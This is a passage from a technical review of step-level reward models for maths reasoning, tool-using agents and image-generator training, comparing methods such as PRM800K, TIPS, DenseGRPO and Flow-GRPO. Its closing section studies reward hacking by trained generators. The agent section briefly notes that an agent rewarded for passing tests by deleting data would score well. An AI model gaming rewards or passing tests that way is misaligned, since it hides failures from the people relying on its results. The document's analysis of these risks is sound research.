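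NARF produces a predicted-outcome score, because every target comes from a finished picture. It therefore also learns the original reward model's errors about finished pictures. Even after the repair, about 30% of pairs were in the wrong order at step 7. The sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so each unfinished image can lead to only one finished picture. The remaining errors come from how little of that picture the judge can detect in the preview.

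Other researchers skip the preview and build the judge from an image generator, which has already learned to process noisy states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, removed the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and added a part that outputs a score. They took 1.4 million pairs of images in which people had marked a favourite, added noise to both images in each pair, and trained the model to score the favourite higher. On a test set of human preferences, the judge picked the favourite 74.0% of the time for clean images, 73.0% halfway up the noise scale, and 65.1% three-quarters of the way up. Most of this ability seems to come from the network's earlier training as a generator. In a lower-resolution comparison on clean images, the pretrained network reached 71.9%, while the same network with random starting weights reached 59.3%.

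DiNa-LRM, a similar judge from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, has uncertainty built into its training. The noise level t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. If two images score r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(2(2t² + 0.01)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 0.2 points means a 92% chance of being preferred when t is 0, but only 58% when t is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model less hard to find a clear winner between two images that are mostly noise. This adjustment raised average accuracy on four test sets from 70.7% to 71.5%.

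DiNa-LRM was most accurate at noise levels between about 0.3 and 0.7, and less accurate on clean images. The test added noise to finished pictures, and a network pretrained on noisy inputs may work best on inputs with some noise, so the result does not show that half-finished pictures are easier to judge than finished ones. The accuracy figures for DRM come from the same kind of test. A generator's real intermediate states may contain mistakes that no noised photograph or finished picture has, so the rankings by Yu and colleagues, which used such states, are better evidence about judging unfinished work.

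Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried their judge as a training reward, in a method called Step-GRPO. From one noisy state, the generator produces six versions of the next state, and each version's advantage is its DRM score relative to the group of six. Since all six share a starting point, the comparison isolates the step just taken. Step-GRPO raised the generator's average score on HPSv3, an automatic measure of human preference, from 8.95 to 10.28. Ordinary GRPO, with the same judge scoring only finished images, reached 10.07, so most of the improvement did not depend on step scores. Step scores mainly sped up training, with Step-GRPO converging about 3.5 times faster in computing time.

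### Human and automatic labels for reasoning steps

For written reasoning, the best-known early test is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used a generator based on GPT-4. Its dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM), rather than obvious failures. They chose these because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

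"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained its process reward model (PRM) on step labels only up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, these labels give the PRM the same information that the outcome reward model (ORM) gets, which is that every step is right. For a wrong solution, they also show where the first mistake is. The PRM's score for a whole solution is the product of the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.16.

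The researchers generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems and had the PRM and the ORM each pick one per problem. The PRM's choices were right 78.2% of the time. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. The researchers then repeated the test on exams released after the model's training data was collected, with 100 solutions per problem.

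| Exam | Problems | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

These scores don't show whether step labels caused the difference, because the ORM was trained on different solutions from the PRM, and about ten times as many. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM provided the labels instead of humans, and all the small judges were trained on the same solutions. Judges trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Among the judges trained on whole-solution labels, those labelled by the large PRM beat those labelled by checking the final answer. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by bad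 reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct.

Human labels are expensive, so most later work took its labels from sampled continuations, as Math-Shepherd does. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba did this for about 500,000 problems, sampling eight continuations from every step. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and a "soft" label is the fraction that do.

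A hard label can easily mark a flawed step as correct. In the baker problem, the model had a 10% chance of reaching $78 after the mistaken line "48 − 30 = 28", because it might correct the slip or make another that cancels it. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one reaches $78 is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the mistaken line would count as correct more often than not. The opposite error happens on difficult problems. If a step is sound but the model can finish the problem from there only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time and the step counts as wrong.

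Generating all these continuations is also slow. OmegaPRM, a method described in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), saves work by searching for the first error. It tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half should contain the error, and so on. For a solution with 16 steps, this takes about four tests instead of 16. The method assumes that continuations started before the first error succeed and those started after it fail, so a continuation that recovers by luck can send the search into the wrong half. *SCAN* (2025) treats the labels as noisy and tries to reduce both the noise and the work of producing them. *LeanPRM* uses its formal proof checks as training labels for a judge that then reads only ordinary language.

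The Qwen team used two tests to compare judges trained on different kinds of labels. In one, the judge chose the best of eight solutions. The other was ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step or marked the whole solution as sound. The judge has to identify that step or report that there is no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores zero.

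| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a language model, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| No judge, majority vote | – | – | 66.2% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though there were the fewest of them. They covered a different set of solutions, which may explain part of the gap. Labels from continuations and from a language model's verdicts can be compared more directly because they cover the same solutions.

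The judge trained on Qwen's continuations did especially badly on hard problems. On the olympiad part of ProcessBench, it approved only 41% of sound solutions, against 87% for the judge trained on human labels. This would be expected if many sound steps had been labelled as wrong because Qwen couldn't finish the problem. The judge trained on Math-Shepherd data had the opposite fault, approving 94% of sound solutions but locating the error in only 7% of flawed ones.

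The ranking nearly reverses when the judges choose among eight solutions, and none of them beats majority voting. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues say this is because the selection test counts only final answers, so a judge gets no credit for rejecting a right answer with bad working and can score lower for doing so. The team also found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest step score to the line containing the final answer, so these models were partly judging outcomes.

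To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the continuations and the language model pointed to the same first error. About 40% of the data remained, and a judge trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgments. After the filtering, hard labels also worked much better than soft ones.

### Finding the first error

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that when ProcessBench was new, trained PRMs mostly did worse on it than language models prompted to check each step. The PRMs also generalised poorly from school and competition problems to harder ones. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) give more recent results in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. GSM8K is the easiest of ProcessBench's four parts, and Omni-MATH is the hardest for most judges.

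| Judge | Training as a judge | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | none | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | verdicts on whole solutions | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | none | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | none | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | continuations and a language model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| SCAN, 4B model | continuations | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
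| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The second row is surprising because that judge was trained without data on which steps were right. In TIPS, the team's method, a language model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if not, regardless of the step labels. Outcome GRPO gives every token the same credit, so this reward also trains the reasoning and the step labels. Training on only 3,200 solutions raised the model's score from 60.3 to 85.2.

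The intuition is that careful checking of steps leads to more right verdicts, so rewarding right verdicts makes careful checking more common. Fan and colleagues also prove a bound in bits of information:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty left once the steps are known

The left side measures how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct, beyond what the model had worked out before writing. Suppose the two possible verdicts are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained judge is wrong 10% of the time, which accounts for 0.47 bits. If knowing which steps are correct would leave no uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If it would leave half a bit, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits. The bound guarantees that the relevant information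 is somewhere in the reasoning, but not that the judge's step labels are accurate.

Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers had a related model give labels without written reasoning, training improved its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. When they trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its step labels got better at first and then worse. It had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without working out where. Outcome training can therefore produce a good step judge, but a developer needs some step labels to check that it has.

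Even an accurate checker may mark the wrong step, because a mistake can look reasonable until something later contradicts it. In a medical case, for example, an early step might settle on the wrong diagnosis, and later steps might all fit it until the proposed treatment clashes with a test result. A judge that reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious line would mark the treatment as the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called PRO that also checks whether each step can support the next one. Where the two checks disagree, PRO splits the passage into smaller steps. It then rewrites the steps most likely to be at fault, one at a time, to see whether the inconsistency goes away.

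On made-up arithmetic chains, PRO and a forward-reading method did about equally well when chains were short. On the longest chains, PRO scored 56.5% and the forward method 46.6%, which is consistent with the idea that errors affect more later steps in longer reasoning. Results on medical reasoning were more mixed. With one model, PRO located 40% of errors instead of 28%, but its accuracy on sound reasoning fell from 82% to 71%, so some of the gain came from flagging errors more often. Penalising the first visibly wrong step during training could leave the step that caused the error unpenalised.

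### Judging the steps of agents

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the idea of ProcessBench to agents that use tools. A step is good if it is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by calling the right tool or fixing an earlier error. A step is bad if the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action without changing anything important. A neutral label covers reasonable steps that achieve little, because an agent often has to look in several places to find what it needs, and a judge shouldn't count the empty searches as mistakes.

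TIPS helped much less here than in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Thinking found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%, and two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. Results also varied by task. One model improved by 17.2 points on research-assistant tasks but lost 3.2 on questions that require combining several documents. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail without taking any clearly invalid step, because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. In terms of their bound, much uncertainty about the outcome remains even when every step's label is known.

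Because sampled continuations are hard to get for agents, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from models that developers have already trained. Reinforcement learning often maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The best policy under that objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. Rearranging gives

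A = β × log(trained model's probability / reference model's probability)

If the reference model calls a certain tool 20% of the time and the trained model calls it 40% of the time, the natural logarithm of the ratio (40/20) is +0.69. If training had cut the probability to 5%, the logarithm would be −1.39. Actions that training made more likely tended to earn reward, so the ratio, which the researchers call the progress advantage, gives them high scores. It needs no step labels or replays, and it holds even when a tool's response is partly random.

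The researchers tested the method by having two agents attempt each task eight times and keeping the attempt it scored highest. Averaged over four benchmarks, Gemma4-4B succeeded in 38.8% of tasks, compared with 33.1% for an average attempt and 45.4% if a perfect judge had chosen. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 62.1%, compared with 54.7% and 67.5%. So the method achieved about half of the possible gain. ThinkPRM-14B, a PRM designed for multi-step reasoning, was hardly better than choosing at random. But on AgentDojo, a set of general tool-using tasks, both agents did better by always taking their most probable action than by using the method to choose among attempts.

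Another test measured how well scores separate successful customer-service runs from failed ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On 50 airline tasks, the progress advantage scored between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the agent, and mostly beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On 114 retail tasks, Sonnet was clearly better for three of the four agents, at 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.68 to 0.72. The researchers chose the best way of averaging the scores separately for each task, which somewhat inflates their method's results, but they report that a single fixed choice still beat the other automatic scores.

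The formula is exact only for a fully optimised policy and its true reference model, and developers rarely publish the reference model. The team trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. With the true reference, the chosen attempt was successful for all 64 puzzles. With the publicly available base model instead, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with a random pick. Even with the true reference, the score measures what earned reward in training, so if training rewarded an agent for passing tests by deleting data, the deletion would score well.

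### Choosing candidates by step scores

The gains from selection depend on more than how well the judge finds errors. Fan and colleagues had several judges choose among eight solutions to maths problems. Majority voting got 67.8% right, a Qwen model got 72.8%, the same model trained with TIPS got 73.3%, and a perfect judge would have got 78.1%. The training raised the model's ProcessBench score by 25 points but its selection accuracy by only half a point. A judge choosing among eight answers mostly needs to recognise wrong ones, and it can often do that without knowing which step failed.

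Scoring unfinished images saves computation because the generator can drop weak candidates early. Yu and colleagues halve the number of candidates every seven steps. Ignoring the computation used for scoring, this lets them start with about 15 pictures for the same computation as finishing six. On the ImageReward scale, a single random picture averaged 0.99, the best of six finished pictures averaged 1.39, and their full method, which also pushes the candidates to differ from one another, averaged 1.68. In a separate test without that feature, NARF raised the ImageReward result from 1.58 to 1.82, but it made almost no difference with another judge, HPSv2.1.

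In these tests the same model chose and graded the pictures, so part of the gain may reflect scoring biases that don't match people's preferences. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used DRM to pick the best of six versions at every denoising step, then scored the final pictures with separate models. The average score from one of these, ImageReward, rose from 1.01 to 1.15, and generation took 3.4 times as long. These models are not fully independent of DRM, which was trained on some of the same human preference datasets.

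The more candidates a search considers, the more likely it is that one of the judge's mistakes decides the result. Suppose that 2% of a model's solutions to a hard problem are correct and score 0.9. Most of the wrong ones score 0.3, but 0.5% of all solutions are wrong and mistakenly score 0.99. The highest-scoring solution in a sample is correct only if the sample contains a correct solution and no wrong one that scores 0.99.

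| Candidates | Chance that the top scorer is right |
|---|---|
| 8 | 14% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

These numbers are invented, but Yu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in real images. Their search turned up pictures with needlessly busy backgrounds and people with oversized heads, because the reward model gave them high scores. The reward model also failed to account for negations, such as in a prompt for a bed frame with no mattress.

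Selection does not always break down at this scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the PRM's advantage was still growing with well over a thousand candidates per problem. The way the researchers built PRM800K may have helped. They repeatedly looked for wrong solutions that the current judge rated highly, which a large search would otherwise select, and had people label the mistakes.

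## Training experiments on image generators

Flow-GRPO, the usual baseline for experiments on rewarding image generators step by step, scores only finished pictures. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator that normally adds no randomness after the starting noise. Reinforcement learning needs varied outputs, so Flow-GRPO adds a little noise at each of ten denoising steps during training. It makes 24 pictures for each prompt and gives all ten steps of a picture the same credit, based on how that picture's score compares with the group average. If step 2 turns a red apple green and step 5 turns it red again, both steps get full credit when the picture turns out well.

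This crude method raised the generator's score from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. In a separate run, it raised the accuracy of text written inside pictures from 59% to 92%. A method that judges intermediate steps has little room to improve on either final score. It could still train the generator faster, or do better on an open-ended measure such as PickScore, a score from a model trained on people's choices between pictures.

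### Sharing a final judgement unequally

Before researchers applied GRPO to image generators, they often trained these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better, and it needs no separate reward model during training. When applied to whole trajectories, it treats every denoising step as equally responsible for the preference. *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (Yang, Chen and Zhou, 2024) instead gives early steps more weight.

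They assume that each step has a hidden reward, and that the quality of a trajectory is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ belongs to the first denoising step and γ is a discount factor. Nobody observes these rewards. But if a generator maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original version, the best such generator satisfies

rₜ = C × log(new probability of the step / original probability) + a term that depends only on the state

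where C sets the strength of the penalty. The progress advantage for agents, described in the previous section, relies on the same kind of relationship. Here it lets Yang and colleagues write a trajectory's quality in terms of probabilities that the generator can compute.

They then use a standard model of preferences, in which the chance that the first picture wins is σ(quality of the first − quality of the second). The function σ turns any number into a probability. The state-only terms are too hard to compute, but Yang and colleagues prove that when C is large enough, there is an equivalent reward for which dropping them can only lower the estimated chance that the preferred picture wins. Training can therefore maximise this lower bound. The resulting loss is

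−log σ(C × weighted average over steps of [log-ratio for the better picture − log-ratio for the worse one])

with weights proportional to γᵗ. Each log-ratio compares the new and original probabilities of one step. Minimising the loss makes the steps of the better trajectory more likely and those of the worse one less likely, and it moves early steps the most. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. With γ = 1 they carry 20%, and the method reduces to DPO with equal weights.

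This derivation does not require γ to be less than 1. Yang and colleagues chose a lower value because early steps determine the outline of a picture, and people tend to check whether a picture contains the right things before they look at its details. To test this choice, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100,000 trajectories, using preferences from HPSv2, a model that predicts human preferences. On 3,200 new prompts, the average HPSv2 score was 27.12 before training, 29.04 after training with equal weights and 30.09 with γ = 0.9. Human raters preferred the discounted version's pictures to the equal-weight version's in 65.1% of comparisons. Even γ = 0.99 made training faster and more stable than equal weights did.

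The discounted version also produced a recognisable subject sooner, which leaves more steps for detail. For the prompt "A green colored rabbit", its previews showed a recognisable rabbit by the third to fifth step, when those from the other versions were still hard to identify. No judge looked at the previews during training, so the experiment supports giving early steps more of the credit for a final verdict, but it does not test the value of judging half-finished pictures.

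*Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DDE, a later method that favours the middle steps instead. DDE starts from a pair of finished pictures with a preference label. It picks a step at random, adds the matching amount of noise to both pictures, has the generator estimate each finished picture in one jump, and applies the label to these estimates. For the part of the trajectory before the chosen step, it uses the known formula for adding noise, with a running correction for the difference between that formula and the generator's behaviour.

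The middle steps get more training as a side effect of this arithmetic. When the loss's input is large, the loss is nearly flat and barely changes the generator. The corrections grow towards the end of denoising, and the weights on the one-jump estimates grow towards the beginning, so both ends get less training. Shi and colleagues compared this weighting with the other two on SDXL, a larger generator.

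| Steps given most weight | CLIP | HPS | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.664 | 2.803 | 2.154 |
| None (equal weights) | 3.699 | 2.806 | 2.191 |
| Early | 3.677 | 2.742 | 2.136 |
| Middle (DDE) | 3.715 | 2.831 | 2.224 |

CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the other two scores predict human preference. Favouring early steps made two of the three scores worse than they were without preference training, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Yang and colleagues. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues trained on trajectories that the generator itself had produced, while Shi and colleagues used a public set of labelled pictures. Shi and colleagues also ran the early-step method as a competitor to their own, and may not have tuned it as well.

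Shi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only steps 200 to 700 of 1,000. It reached a CLIP score of 0.332, compared with 0.331 for training on every step and 0.320 before training. This suggests that a trainer can skip half the steps without loss, but the 0.001 difference is too small to show that the middle steps matter most.

### Why a final label can mislead at a single step

Shi and colleagues also applied the preference label directly to the noisy images instead of to estimates of the finished ones. On the scale used in the table, this lowered the CLIP score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 3.200 to 3.168, while the full method raised it to 3.414. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation based on the randomness of denoising. When denoising is random, a noisy state's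 quality is the average score of all the pictures it can lead to, and a single finished picture is only one sample from that set.

Suppose layout A leads to pictures that score 0.7 on average and layout B to pictures that score 0.6, but the one picture drawn from A scores 0.5 and the one from B scores 0.8. A preference label based on these two pictures favours B at every step, even though A is the better layout. Ren and colleagues found real pairs of trajectories in which the ranking of the intermediate states conflicted with the ranking of the finished pictures.

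Ren and colleagues also show that comparing steps from different trajectories can push the generator towards the rejected picture. Step 5 of one trajectory and step 5 of another start from different noisy images, so the training update depends partly on the difference between those images.

The TailorPO method makes two versions of the next state from the same noisy image, ranks them with a step-level score, trains on that pair, and continues from the better one. An earlier method, SPO, also branched from a shared state, but unlike TailorPO it trained a separate judge to score noisy images. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, TailorPO reached higher reward scores than earlier preference methods. However, two versions of a late step can look almost identical, which leaves little to learn from. A variant therefore uses the reward model to push the better version towards a higher score before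 training on the pair.

### How DenseGRPO scores each step

*DenseGRPO* measures how much each step changes the expected final score. Its training loop has five parts:

1. The generator makes 24 pictures for a prompt in ten noisy steps, and the trainer saves every intermediate state.
2. From each saved state, the trainer switches off the injected noise and has the generator finish the picture. Without that noise, a state leads to exactly one picture.
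3. An ordinary reward model scores this picture, and the state receives the same score.
4. Each step's reward is its gain in score.
5. The trainer subtracts the group's average gain for that step and divides by the standard deviation, so step 3 of one trajectory competes only with step 3 of the other 23.

Previewing the finished picture from every state adds 55 denoising steps to each ten-step trajectory, because the first state has ten steps to go, the next has nine, and so on.

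In the full version of DenseGRPO, the reward model scores, for each step, the finished picture that the generator would have made if the randomness had stopped there. DenseGRPO can therefore give each step its own reward while using the reward model only on finished pictures, which it was trained to score.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* describes TempFlow-GRPO as a method that denoises without randomness, adds noise at one step to create several branches, and finishes each branch without further noise. Any difference between the finished pictures must therefore come from the noisy step. TempFlow-GRPO counts as an outcome method because it compares the scores of finished pictures, but those pictures are much like DenseGRPO's previews.

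DenseGRPO also changes how much noise the generator adds at each step. Flow-GRPO uses a single noise setting, a = 0.7, for the whole trajectory. DenseGRPO found that with this setting, almost every sample had a negative gain near the end of denoising. The added noise was damaging nearly finished pictures, and the group comparison could only reward the sample it damaged least. Lowering the setting to 0.5 balanced the gains but made the samples more alike, while raising it to 0.8 made the samples more varied but the gains less balanced.

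They therefore tuned the noise separately for each step. If the numbers of positive and negative gains at a step were nearly equal, they raised its noise level by 0.01, and otherwise they lowered it by 0.01. After repeating this many times, they fixed the levels and began training. In a separate test with Flow-GRPO's original noise setting, DenseGRPO still did better than Flow-GRPO, so the new noise levels explain only part of the improvement.

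The researchers compared three ways of assigning credit on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One of them, CoCA, divides the final score according to how similar the intermediate images are to one another, without scoring the images themselves.

| Reward used in training | Before training | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO with CoCA | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
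| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.63 | 24.64 |

Each row shows results on the measure used as the training reward. The improvement over Flow-GRPO is small on the first two measures, where there was little room to improve. On PickScore, step gains added 1.33 points to Flow-GRPO's result, and unequal sharing added 0.32. These results are some of the best evidence that scoring intermediate states can do more than redistribute a final score, although the researchers had to adapt CoCA from an older type of generator themselves.

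### How finished the previews need to be

The advantage of scoring each step depends on good previews of the finished picture. DenseGRPO repeats the PickScore experiment with previews that need less computation because they estimate the picture in one or two steps instead of taking all the remaining ones. Previews made with more steps gave better results, and the one-step version did worse than Flow-GRPO, which trains on the final score alone.

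This is probably because reward models misjudge blurry early previews, as they did in the previous section's ranking tests. DenseGRPO credits each step only with its own gain, so these errors do not cancel. If the preview after step 2 scores 0.1 too high, step 2 gets 0.1 too much credit and step 3 gets 0.1 too little.

Twenty training iterations took 11 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) with one-jump previews, 13 with two jumps and 19 with full previews. Full previews still did best in runs of equal training time, so computation was better used on accurate previews than on more iterations with poor ones.

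The full previews also seem accurate enough to avoid the short-sightedness that can come from ignoring later gains. *DenseGRPO* reports that the predicted scores stayed close to the final ones and ranked the samples in the same order at every step. A simpler version, which rewarded each step with the score of the resulting state instead of the gain, also did better than Flow-GRPO. That version compares states reached at the same step, much as an outcome reward compares finished pictures.

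The evidence on how many jumps are enough is mixed. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* uses five in its method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, and states in the main text that one to three give noisy scores and weaken training. In an appendix experiment, however, two, five and eight jumps gave similar results, so two may be enough for some setups. That experiment did not include one jump and therefore does not conflict with DenseGRPO's result.

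### Faster learning with step gains

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO also rewards each step with its gain in preview score, but it starts all the pictures in a group from the same noise, so differences between their scores can come only from the randomness during denoising. The researchers plotted two such trajectories whose preview scores crossed several times before ending at about the same value. Flow-GRPO would have treated their steps almost identically, including those that made a picture temporarily worse.

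The method also differs from DenseGRPO in how it normalises gains. DenseGRPO compares gains separately at each step, while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO compares all the gains in a group together. This made-up example has two pictures and two steps:

| Step | Picture | Gain | Credit, separate | Credit, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | +0.30 | +1 | +1.66 |
| Early | B | +0.10 | −1 | −0.09 |
| Late | A | +0.03 | +1 | −0.70 |
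| Late | B | +0.01 | −1 | −0.87 |

With separate normalisation, a late difference of 0.02 counts as much as an early difference of 0.20. If small late differences are mostly noise, that noise influences training as much as the layout does. Normalising the gains together keeps the early difference ten times as large as the late one. It also gives both late steps negative credit, even though both improved their pictures. Over many samples this effect largely averages out, because pushing down all the late steps equally does not favour one over another.

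In the researchers' experiment, normalising the gains together made learning much faster, but both versions eventually reached similar rewards. Early steps had the largest gains on average, which fits the reasoning behind Yang and colleagues' discount. Here the emphasis on early steps comes from measured gains, so nobody has to choose a discount factor.

The previews make each training iteration slower. The researchers report that their method takes 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as Flow-GRPO to generate its samples. Their timings match this for the reward models PickScore and UnifiedReward, but for ImageReward the ratio is 3.8 (29.8 seconds against 7.9). But the method needed a third to a half as many iterations to reach a given reward, and the researchers report that it converged 20% to 40% faster in actual time.

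Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four main settings and reached a clearly higher final reward in three. The difference was smaller when the researchers trained both methods on PickScore and then tested them on GenEval, which the training had not targeted. Without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that makes pictures follow their prompts more closely, both scored 0.60. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, with most of the difference in counting and placing objects. These close scores suggest that crediting each step for its gain mainly saves training time, at least in runs of ordinary length.

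Step gains may also make training more stable. With a reward based mostly on text accuracy, Flow-GRPO's training broke down after about 500 iterations, while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO kept improving. Flow-GRPO also broke down when trained on UnifiedReward, a large model that reads the prompt and rates the picture. But *DenseGRPO* reports that Flow-GRPO reached 92% text accuracy, so the breakdown on text must depend on details of the setup, such as guidance or the exact mix of rewards.

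### Why Flow-GRPO scores 0.72 in one paper and 0.95 in another

In a longer run that used GenEval itself as the reward, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.87 after 400 GPU hours. The researchers compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but *DenseGRPO* lists Flow-GRPO at 0.95 on the same benchmark with the same generator, the same score that Flow-GRPO's creators reported.

Training length probably explains the difference. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO did not rerun this baseline but took the 0.72 from the Flow-GRPO paper, and its appendix lists it as the score after 400 GPU hours. The 0.95 comes from a much longer run. DenseGRPO, which follows Flow-GRPO's settings, trained for 4,500 iterations on GenEval. Even at 11 GPU hours per 20 iterations, the rate for its previews that take the least compute, that would take about 2,500 GPU hours. Flow-GRPO makes no previews, so it would need somewhat less, but still far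 more than 400.

If this is right, the comparison supports the claim that step gains improved the generator more for the same amount of computation. It does not show that step gains lead to a better generator in the end, because 0.87 is lower than Flow-GRPO's eventual 0.95. It is also not a controlled test of speed, because the two scores come from different teams, whose hardware and code may have differed. *DenseGRPO* offers a fairer comparison of final results, in which the advantage of step gains on GenEval is 0.02.

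### Whether step rewards make reward hacking worse

DenseGRPO tests for reward hacking by giving the trained generators a separate set of prompts and scoring the pictures with models that did not supply the reward. On one of these models, DeQA, which rates visual quality, the untrained generator scored 4.07.

| Reward used in training | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, with CoCA | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
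| GenEval | 4.01 | 3.92 | 3.83 |
| Text accuracy | 4.06 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.06 |

DenseGRPO had the lowest visual quality in all three tasks. The tradeoff between benchmark score and visual quality was worst on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects are in the right places, so an ugly picture can still score well. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score by 0.32 and lowered the DeQA score by 0.06. DenseGRPO raised GenEval by another 0.02 and lowered DeQA by another 0.18. UnifiedReward, which the researchers also used as an outside check, fell from 3.18 to 3.03, just below the untrained generator's 3.06.

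Training on PickScore gave more balanced results. DenseGRPO's pictures scored higher than Flow-GRPO's for aesthetics (6.35 against 5.92) and on ImageReward (1.41 against 1.28), and about the same on UnifiedReward. Only the DeQA score fell, to roughly the level of the untrained generator. Some of these scorers were trained on similar kinds of human judgement, so they may miss the same flaws as PickScore.

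*DenseGRPO* acknowledges the problem and attributes it to the accuracy of the step rewards. A more precise signal helps the generator learn what the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. This is consistent with the theory, in which training on gains keeps every flaw in the final score. More accurate previews only correct errors about which step deserves credit, so the reward model's errors about which pictures are good remain.

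It is also possible that DenseGRPO shows more hacking simply because it has optimised further. Its generator moved slightly further from the original than Flow-GRPO's, which the researchers attribute to wider exploration under the new noise levels. A direct test would stop DenseGRPO at Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 and compare the quality of their pictures. If quality were the same, step rewards would only make hacking happen sooner, and a developer could keep the savings by stopping early. *DenseGRPO* plots each task's own score throughout training but gives DeQA and the other outside scores only for the final generators, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

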